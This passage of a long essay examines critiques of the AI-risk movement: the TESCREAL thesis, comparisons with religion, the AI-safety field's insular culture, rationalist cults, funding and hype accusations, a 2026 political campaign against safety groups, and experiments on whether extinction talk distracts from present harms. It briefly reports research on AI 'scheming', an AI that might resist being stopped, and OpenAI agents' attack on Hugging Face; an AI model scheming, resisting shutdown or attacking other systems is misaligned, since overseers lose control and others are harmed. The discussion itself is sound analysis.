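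Gebru and Torres start their genealogy with Francis Galton, whose followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because eugenicists developed it in the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres then tie the other six movements to transhumanism, saying that all seven share ancestors and members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, hold discriminatory attitudes (including an obsession with IQ), and have the support of billionaires.

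The movements do overlap. Brennan, who defends them, admits that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything to do with AI but share several unusual assumptions: human minds are nothing special, the future will get very strange very soon, and intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan says a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* uses TESCREAL to explain the common origins of AI's boosters and doomers, which is useful to an outsider reading either side for the first time.

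Rejecting a premise because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy. Galton also introduced statistical correlation, which people who detest eugenics still use. The origins are still a reason to examine the movement's values closely, including whom its members imagine living in the future they want to protect.

Gebru and Torres also say the prominent people who warn of extinction think the benefits of AGI are worth the risk. This is true of several heads of AI companies but not of Yudkowsky, who wants a ban. Torres also supports a moratorium, and so is closer on policy to Yudkowsky than to Sam Altman.

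James Hughes and Eli Sennesh have criticized the TESCREAL thesis from the left. They were still making this argument in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, which introduces Hughes as the director of IEET, the think tank that published Goertzel's post, and Sennesh as a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They compare the thesis to a conspiracy theory because it treats many philosophies as one toxic bundle promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They call the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They accept that the philosophies have flaws and want a left-wing futurism that would correct them.

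The word "conspiracy" is unfair. One effective altruist who read their essay pointed out that nearly all the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by genetic selection. People have published these links under their own names, so no secret plot is needed to explain them. Hughes and Sennesh have a better complaint, that the acronym lumps together people who disagree with each other as if they were one group with one purpose. As Brennan notes, plenty of effective altruists accept the argument about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

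*Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit an idea by inventing a set that contains it along with several bad things, so the method would work equally well against any idea. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the method to Gebru and Torres, who invented it, and finds that what they say about millenarianism echoes Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that genealogy is right, it does not refute them, just as theirs does not refute Bostrom.

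Torres's main moral worry is that longtermists will sacrifice living people for trillions who may never exist. Brennan answers that this disagreement is mostly about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everybody within thirty years, whatever they believe about distant generations. Brennan seems right about that, so the disagreement depends mostly on the five premises, which the TESCREAL paper was never designed to test.

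### Worldviews and machine gods

Other writers treat the belief as a single, connected worldview. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits the industry's appetite for growth, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Becker also disputes the physics and biology behind the promises, so his argument doesn't rest on motive alone. However, he mainly targets the promised paradise, and superintelligence could still be dangerous even if that paradise is impossible.

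Sigal Samuel, a journalist who trained in philosophy, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. Soares objected to the word "risk", saying that nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk". Samuel found the book's arguments alarmingly compelling, but she also found it compelling to read people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity. She compares the experience to seeing a drawing as a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Normally she can weigh an argument against its counterargument, but here she couldn't hold both in mind. She concluded that these were two worldviews, each a bundle of assumptions, ways of reading evidence, and values.

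This describes Yudkowsky and Soares well, and helps explain why the same chatbot transcript strikes one reader as an alien drive and another as a bad imitation of a novel. But the headline is wrong to say that doomers aren't making an argument, because Samuel explains their argument herself. The description doesn't fit Alexander at all, since his figure of 20 per cent takes both views into account.

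The political scientist Henry Farrell says most of the rationalists he has met are decent people, often unusually so, but he objects to the metaphor of a machine god. Once people accept that a god is coming, he argues, the only question left is whether it will be kind. He observes that AI 2027 and AI 2040 agree almost exactly about what AI will become and differ over whether people manage to tame it. He instead sees AI as a social and cultural technology, one more way for people to use knowledge that no individual could hold. He quotes the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who reacted to the Navier–Stokes news in this spirit. Many of Guillen's colleagues thought the news was a nightmare, but Guillen thought mathematicians could take pride in it because the model had learned from their work.

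Farrell also says why he doubts the danger. He considers three propositions: that intelligence greater than ours is possible, that high intelligence is practically impossible without strong intentions of its own, and that today's kind of AI leads to superintelligence. He finds the first extremely likely and the other two very unlikely. He gives no figures, but 95, 10 and 10 per cent would fit his words, and they multiply to

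0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

The middle proposition, that intelligence always brings goals, is stronger than the advocates need. They need only show that somebody will build an intelligent system that pursues goals, and companies already sell AI agents. If that weaker claim has a probability of 90 per cent, the product rises to about 9 per cent. Farrell says he may be wrong about the probabilities, and his complaint about the metaphor doesn't depend on them.

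Others use the comparison as a plain insult. In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on Fox News that effective altruists at the AI companies belong to "a doomsday cult" that has prophesied the end since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing". Townhall (2026), a conservative site that took his side, quotes him at length. His history is wrong, since Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines in the 1960s. Sankar also wants Americans to put AI to work, and his company sells software for doing so.

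### What a true warning would look like

A warning's resemblance to religion counts against it only if false warnings resemble religion more often than true ones do. The table compares the case for AI risk with the prediction of the second coming and with the warning, which has largely proved right, that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet.

| Feature | Second coming | Climate change | AI risk |
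|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster is coming unless people change | yes | yes | yes |
| Supporters must act and give money now | often | yes | yes |
| Human pride or greed is to blame | yes | often | often |
| Those who get it right reach a paradise | yes | no | for some advocates |
| Believers may escape death | yes | no | for some advocates |
| Outsiders can check the theory before the end | no | yes | partly |

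The first three rows don't help us judge whether the danger is real. Singler is right that prophecy combines a moral commentary with a call to act, but a good fire warning also does both. Anyone who had found a real danger would sound urgent and ask for money.

The rows about paradise and death do separate AI from climate. Suppose one warning in five is true, and that a promise of paradise accompanies 10 per cent of true warnings and 40 per cent of false ones (these numbers are invented). A listener who knew only that a warning came with such a promise should lower its probability from 20 per cent to about 6:

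0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.06

Someone who can't judge the argument has good reason to give less weight to an advocate who wants to live forever. This applies fully to Kurzweil and partly to Yudkowsky, but not to advocates who have no interest in living forever.

The last row matters most. Climate scientists could point to rising temperatures decades before the worst effects, while no prophet has had comparable early evidence. AI-risk advocates fall between the two, because outsiders can test only some of their claims.

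*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and raises the concern that religious stories have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the risk from AI relative to climate change. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. A hundredfold gap between two such judgements could easily reflect which story is more gripping, but it could also reflect that an AI, unlike the climate, might resist people's efforts to stop it.

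Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* compares AI risk with past predictions that technology would end civilisation, including by nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and heat, and observes that civilisation is still here. It adds that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

Palladium reports that fear of a technological apocalypse became popular only after the First World War, when people had watched machine guns kill men by the hundred. It finds no such fear in the 1770s. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons, he realised that air power would transform war and hoped it might persuade kings to give war up. In the 1860s and after, British and other intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public barely noticed. The fear therefore followed evidence, at least at the start, whereas a permanent human appetite for doom should have produced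 it as soon as machines appeared.

Those first alarms were also partly right. Writers between the wars reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive, and nuclear bombs were built within a generation. Some predicted the bombing of cities, though they overestimated how much it would affect the outcome of wars. They were wrong that civilisation would collapse, but the same fears helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the building of warships. The warnings may therefore look like false alarms partly because people acted on them.

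Nuclear winter, also on Palladium's list, was a conditional prediction. In the 1980s, scientists warned that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests after a large nuclear war. There has been no such war, so the survival of civilisation doesn't count against their warning. The claim "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is also conditional.

A record of failed apocalyptic predictions is also weaker evidence about extinction than about smaller catastrophes, such as famines, which leave survivors to record them. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so anyone who counts such predictions will find that none has yet come true.

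### How the field makes its knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies at Berkeley, and her co-authors asked how the AI-safety community keeps itself going. Their 2024 paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studies the community's epistemic culture, or shared way of producing knowledge, through its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

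Ahmed and her co-authors begin with an imaginary student who wants to do good with computers. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, she reads papers on the same forums about how to make such models safer. At every stage, the people who advise her share one set of ideas. The researchers argue that recruiting and research reinforce each other in this way, and that the community's members then carry its views into companies, universities and government. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes her wider interest as who gets to define what AI is and what it is for.

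The paper is about practices, and says little that would decide whether AI is dangerous. Every science has an epistemic culture. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina made the term well known with a study of particle physicists and molecular biologists, and nobody concluded that particles don't exist. But a shared culture does affect how much agreement is worth. If the errors in n people's estimates all have correlation r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

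n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.3, the group is equivalent to about three independent forecasters. Agreement among 100 members of one community may therefore deserve only as much weight as agreement among three strangers. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety, and the same formula would also reduce the weight of a consensus among sceptics.

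Ahmed has since interviewed members of the community, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk that would present preliminary findings. Some members responded to the 2024 paper on LessWrong, where someone who had no part in writing it had posted the abstract and introduction. The post drew three comments. One reader couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that it was someone else's paper, and the third comment was a suggestion to improve the formatting.

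Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a fuller account, based on interviews with researchers in and around the field. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, also a big funder of AI safety, and this makes the article's criticism more credible. Funders, researchers and company staff often live near one another in Berkeley and San Francisco, and many are friends, housemates or couples. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, said it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

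There are decent reasons to publish on forums rather than in traditional venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says the fastest conferences take three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The publication Transformer also finds that LessWrong hosts detailed, quick and good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely offer. But to join the more selective Alignment Forum, an author needs the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

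Transformer's most specific warning concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. It quotes a paper that compares this work with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. Researchers who badly wanted to find language saw it in whatever the apes did. Scheming research comes mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect superintelligence soon, so they too may read more into a machine's behaviour than is there. The critics who drew this comparison take the danger seriously and want better experiments. Although their explanation concerns researchers' motives, it is useful because it helps identify which results independent researchers should try to reproduce.

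AI safety researchers are also divided from AI ethics researchers, who study the harm AI does now. Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in each group connect mostly with their own side, and the links between the groups are fragile. To each group, its isolation looks like the other's failing.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which people in the field listed insularity, a lack of independent thought, too much reliance on theory and the promotion of fringe views among the community's mistakes. Many criticised MIRI, and some questioned parts of the usual story of an AI takeover. Members of a cult would not criticise it so readily. However, all the interviewees already took the risk of extinction at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out the people most committed to the gloomiest view.

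### Reporters at the dinner table

Journalists have generally made shorter visits but seen more of everyday life. The British science writer Tom Chivers met rationalists in London and California for *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). One of them, the software engineer Paul Crowley, told him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age." In Berkeley, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality took him through an exercise in which he weighed his reasoned opinion against his gut feeling. He found little wrong with the AI-risk argument but instinctively rejected it. The exercise upset him because he realized that he half believed the argument after all.

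Unlike most recruiting, Salamon's method didn't ask Chivers to trust her. But it treated his reluctance as something to work through, when it might have been a sign of a false premise he couldn't yet identify. Chivers considered and rejected the charge that the rationalists are a cult. He also argued that psychoanalysing people who worry about AI can't establish the truth about it. He liked his subjects, and they had agreed to meet him, so his book is better on how the thoughtful ones reason than on what the community is like for people who have a bad time there.

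For a 2024 New Yorker article, Andrew Marantz visited Katja Grace in Berkeley, the researcher who had found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. People in her circle asked one another for their p(doom) as others might ask about work. That habit can lead newcomers to adopt a figure before thinking about the premises. It also brings disagreement into the open, since a guest who says 5 percent and a guest who says 90 percent then have reason to explain their estimates.

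Ellen Huet's 2023 reporting for Bloomberg was much darker. Women told her that men in the Bay Area scene had harassed or abused them, and some said work, housing and romance overlapped so much that complaining was risky. Transformer found the same overlap and treated it mainly as a danger to good research.

### What a few groups can show

The worst case is the Zizians, a small group named after the online pseudonym of its central figure. Its members came from the rationalist community, adopted an extreme moral code and turned against the community's institutions. In 2019 police arrested four people at a protest outside a reunion held by the Center for Applied Rationality. Investigators have since linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of two people associated with it. Prosecutors have charged several other people associated with the group.

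Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, asked in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk why the community has produced so many cults. Brennan talked to people who had been in or near several of these groups, and attributed the problem partly to Yudkowsky's early essays, which gave readers the impression that they could learn to think far better than other people and help save the world. Newcomers who found that the essays hadn't transformed them were vulnerable to someone who claimed to know the missing technique.

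The groups shared some bad habits. Members cut themselves off from outsiders and spent long hours examining one another's minds for hidden faults. They also took ideas seriously, which rationalists consider a virtue, and acted on conclusions that most people would have taken as a sign of an error in the reasoning. Groups whose members had ordinary jobs, or a practical task that could visibly fail, did better.

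Belief in a coming catastrophe plays a part in this account, because a leader can ask for almost any sacrifice if the world is at stake. But isolation and idleness can explain why some groups were harmful, and the belief can't, because the much larger number of people who went home after the meeting shared it.

Brennan's earlier essay also argues that if one person in ten thousand thinks it acceptable to send death threats, critics of a large movement will get them, even though the other 9,999 have done nothing wrong. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* connects a later attack with the writings of AI's "doomers". People in AI safety condemned the attack, while some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it. The campaign group PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

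Friendly visits are no better as a guide to how common abuse is. Suppose that one member in ten has behaved abusively, and a reporter gets to know twenty members picked at random. The chance of meeting none of the abusers is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. Real reporters don't meet a random twenty. Chivers met people who were willing to talk to a sympathetic author, and a reporter who investigates abuse will naturally look for people who have suffered it. To find out whether the argument about AI makes such groups more likely, a researcher would have to count them among the rationalists and among comparable people, for example young activists or start-up founders who also share houses and think their work will change the world.

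## Funding, careers and the charge of hype

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used an old idea from economics to explain why people were warning about AI. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought drinking was wicked, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists sincerely think AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who would earn more if regulation kept start-ups out of the market. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, paid by universities, think tanks and campaign groups to spread panic.

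Critics have since made three charges about money and attention, often together: that advocates earn their living from fear, that AI companies encourage fear to advertise their products or to win rules that suit them, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Who pays the advocates

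AI safety has rich backers, the best known of which is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp put Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety research at $336 million in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They took the figure from a 2023 overview. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, one of the organisations OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

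Coefficient's chief executive expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on the companies' value. If so, safety groups have a financial reason to go easy on the companies. That is a real worry, but it is nearly the opposite of the charge that these groups are paid to be afraid.

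The most detailed recent version of the charge is The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. It traces the careers and donors behind *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to slow down automated AI research. Some of the links are weak. One leader of a group that supported the letter was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. But the leader worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after Bankman-Fried's business had collapsed. The article also describes the pro-regulation group Public First as funded mainly by Anthropic, but Anthropic had given $20 million by the end of June, a quarter of the total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First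 Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The Stanford Review and Transformer both found that many AI-risk advocates know one another and share funders. These ties would exist whether funding had shaped the advocates' beliefs or they had reached them honestly, since people who share a worry tend to join the same organisations.

When effective altruists discussed *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* online, the subject of pay came up. One reader accused Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote the essay and run the AI company Mechanize, of motivated reasoning. Another made the same accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares, writing that MIRI pays them $600,000 and $235,000 a year and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low. American charities have to publish their leaders' pay in their tax filings, so anyone can check such figures. Yudkowsky responded to the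 argument but did not dispute the figure given for his pay.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much a person would lose by changing his mind, not on the size of his salary. Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could presumably earn more by going back to industry. Mechanize's founders have much more at stake, because even a 1 per cent chance of a billion dollars is worth $10 million on average. One of them granted that this made the accusation more plausible against him than against Yudkowsky, but replied that he had been publishing his doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company.

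Yudkowsky's defence was similar. In 2001 he told his institute's main donor, who was paying for rapid progress towards AI, that the project might first have to solve alignment. In the early 2020s he changed course again, from technical research to public warnings. He added that a supporter had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Both men have a good case. The reader who brought up MIRI's salaries said they had done so to show how easy such accusations are to make.

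The timing also counts against the charge. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Yudkowsky has been warning about superintelligence since the 2000s. In 2009 his institute's entire budget was smaller than his reported salary today, so the money that came later can't explain why he first came to believe in the danger.

The charge of hype also doesn't explain why people give up good jobs to issue warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Robert O'Callahan, whose team at Google was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, left in September 2026 because he thought AI was already moving too fast. Resigning isn't always a sacrifice. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and reportedly pays some researchers as much as $450,000, though he could hardly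 have expected to get richer by leaving.

Money can still distort the public debate without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have thought about the danger and 100 of them consider it serious (these numbers are invented). A foundation pays 50 of the 100 to write about it full time, while 5 of the other 900 do so at their own expense. The public then hears from 55 people, of whom 91 per cent are worried, although only 10 per cent of the researchers are and nobody has lied. This is the part of the charge that is justified, and it is a reason to be careful when counting how many experts sound worried.

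### Fear as advertising

The science writer Philip Ball made the charge of hype in Prospect in autumn 2026. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that boosters and doomers differ less than people suppose, since "both ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". He was dismayed that journalists who reported Jacob Coxon's warning rarely asked where such claims come from. Ball thinks the companies' leaders now believe their own myth, so he doesn't accuse the companies of simple lying.

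A writer at Talking Points Memo found it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while also saying it has a significant chance of exterminating everyone, perhaps within two or three years. The writer also observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both AI's developers and the people sounding the alarm. This overlap suggests an explanation other than marketing, which is that someone who thinks a dangerous machine is coming whatever happens may want to be the one who builds it.

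Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collect critics' explanations of how fear might help AI companies. According to these critics, talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful, which impresses investors and recruits. It also puts executives at the centre of discussions about regulation, and turns those discussions towards an imaginary machine and away from copyright, surveillance and badly paid workers. Bristow and colleagues add that academics who talk about extinction may help the companies without meaning to. But these benefits don't show that companies encourage fear in order to gain them.

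The best evidence that fear of AI can promote it comes from the advocates' own history. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argues that the advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by persuading people that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful. Elon Musk did help to create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw. But in that case the advocates promoted AI by accident, and they feared the technology themselves.

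A separate charge is that AI companies seek rules that favour them. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to create an "AI cartel". Amodei had called for slower development and outside monitoring in September 2026, and the article predicts that the cost of compliance would drive out smaller rivals. Compliance costs can have this effect. If inspections cost every company $10 million a year, one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. A rule that covered only the largest models would spare the start-up, so the effect depends heavily on how legislators write the rule. Even a rule that enriched Anthropic might be a good one, because the company's profits don't show whether the case for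 the rule is right.

How the companies spend their money is more informative than who might benefit. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's call, and according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* he said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future with Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), this super PAC, a campaign group that raises money to influence elections, opposes candidates who want AI regulation. When it began in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would also help counter the case for regulation made by Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

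Altman's statements and Brockman's funding conflict less than they seem to. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the aim of Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, as federal regulation in place of state regulation. A mild federal law that replaced strict state laws would suit a large company well. OpenAI's leaders may therefore want some regulation but prefer it weak, and critics who suspect them of seeking favourable rules have a point.

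Anthropic's conduct fits its statements better, since it has funded a campaign for regulation. But a company that wanted to shut out its rivals would do that too, as would one that sincerely feared AI. The commercial harm Anthropic has suffered for its warnings is better evidence that they are not a sales technique. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that President Trump's allies have made Amodei the face of AI "doomerism" just as the company prepares to sell shares, which worries investors. Meanwhile, the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft, which also sell AI, are trying to win over the public with a more cheerful message.

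Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, gives the advocates' usual reply to the charge that their warnings are marketing. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees keep having to resign to speak. That is some evidence against a deliberate campaign of fear, but a company might prefer that only its chief executive speak about the risk. The incidents of 2026 are harder to explain as publicity, since OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face and so didn't choose that story.

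The charge does not fit the industry as a whole, because more money has gone to a pro-AI super PAC than to groups that campaign for AI safety. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, puts contributions and commitments to the super PAC, Leading the Future, at more than $140 million, mostly from AI executives and investors. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, reported $80 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (July 2026) described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising.

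### The campaign against safety groups

After Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, a campaign against the people issuing warnings began almost at once. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy. A memo then circulated in the White House accusing the movement of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring shrimp to families. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, say its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the movement's organisations part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

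Much of this was guilt by association. The memo discussed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying any of them directly to Amodei, who denies belonging to the movement.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asked whether the critics were running the sort of funded campaign they complained about. Writing for the newsletter Model Republic, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine were long-standing, and the use of each jumped immediately after Coxon's resignation.

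Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen's investment firm and other political groups close to the industry. He also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who see the fears as industry hype. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism too.

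His evidence shows that people with a stake in AI helped to spread the attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they acted together. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, so people who disagreed with him would have replied in the same few days even if they had never spoken to one another. A search for attacks also leaves out the accounts that praised Coxon. A researcher would have to run the same analysis on those accounts to know whether the attackers' ties to one another were unusual, since many of Coxon's supporters presumably have such ties as well.

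Payments would be stronger evidence than timing. *The Influence Machine* describes an influencer campaign connected with Build American AI, in which the audience would see a lifestyle creator giving a personal opinion but not who had paid for it. If that is accurate, it is a clearer case of bought opinion than anything the Stanford Review found. The leaders of Leading the Future see themselves as the underdogs. In Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, they present their group as the answer to "a vast force" that wants to slow AI down.

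The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll for Politico in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the attacks began, but with so much other AI news that month, nobody can tell how much the attacks contributed.

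### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line but defends discussing both present and future risks. A House of Lords committee also thought that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who fears that regulators focused on "a future fantasy" will overlook where the power lies.

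Swoboda and colleagues criticised the logic of this argument, but whether it is true depends on what people actually do. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the effect could go either way. If attention to AI's dangers is fixed, more attention to extinction means less for bias and privacy. But warnings about extinction might also make people pay more attention to AI as a whole. If the total is 100 units, 60 of which go to present harms, and it grows to 150 split evenly, present harms get 75. Their share has dropped from 60 per cent to 50, so people who work on them may feel pushed aside even though these harms get more attention than before.

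He mentions two early studies. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after two famous open letters about AI risk, though the release of GPT-4 could also have caused the rise. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics.

The largest test came from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite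 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, or how much it would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate harms. If the headlines distract people from those harms, the numbers should be negative.

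| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
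| June | impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, researchers should expect three or four false alarms by chance, so they adjusted the P-values upwards to compensate.

Six of the seven changes are positive. The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result is awkward for the paper's title, and it only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it. By a calculation from the published figures, the June result is hard to reconcile with a drop in perceived impact of more than about 0.2 points out of ten. Immediate harms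 remained the greater worry throughout, since people thought AI more capable of causing them and more likely to do so.

But a participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiment also supplied the headlines. A newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about faulty welfare software, and readers can't worry about a story they never see. Five headlines read in one sitting are also a poor substitute for years of coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

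Müller and Spielkamp make the institutional version of this charge. They argue that anyone who multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people will always put preventing extinction ahead of human rights today. That is a fair objection to some longtermists but, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, it doesn't apply to an estimate as high as Alexander's.

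The $336 million shows that AI safety is well funded, but AI ethics lost funding only if the money would otherwise have gone there. Open Philanthropy comes out of a movement whose other main causes are global poverty and factory farming, so the money more likely came at the expense of those causes.

As evidence of influence on legislation, Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led nine forums on AI policy. The placement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had access to lawmakers, and it is reasonable to worry about who pays for a senator's advice. But it does little to show that lawmakers were distracted from other issues, because only one of the forums was about doomsday scenarios, and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

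## Surveys and structured debates: do the two sides misunderstand each other?

AI-risk advocates often say that their critics have never encountered the argument. Many critics answer that they know it well and think it is wrong. Karnofsky came to agree with the advocates, but he was relying on conversations in San Francisco. Researchers have since surveyed experts, paid people on opposing sides to study each other's case for two months, and used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews.

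### Who knows the words

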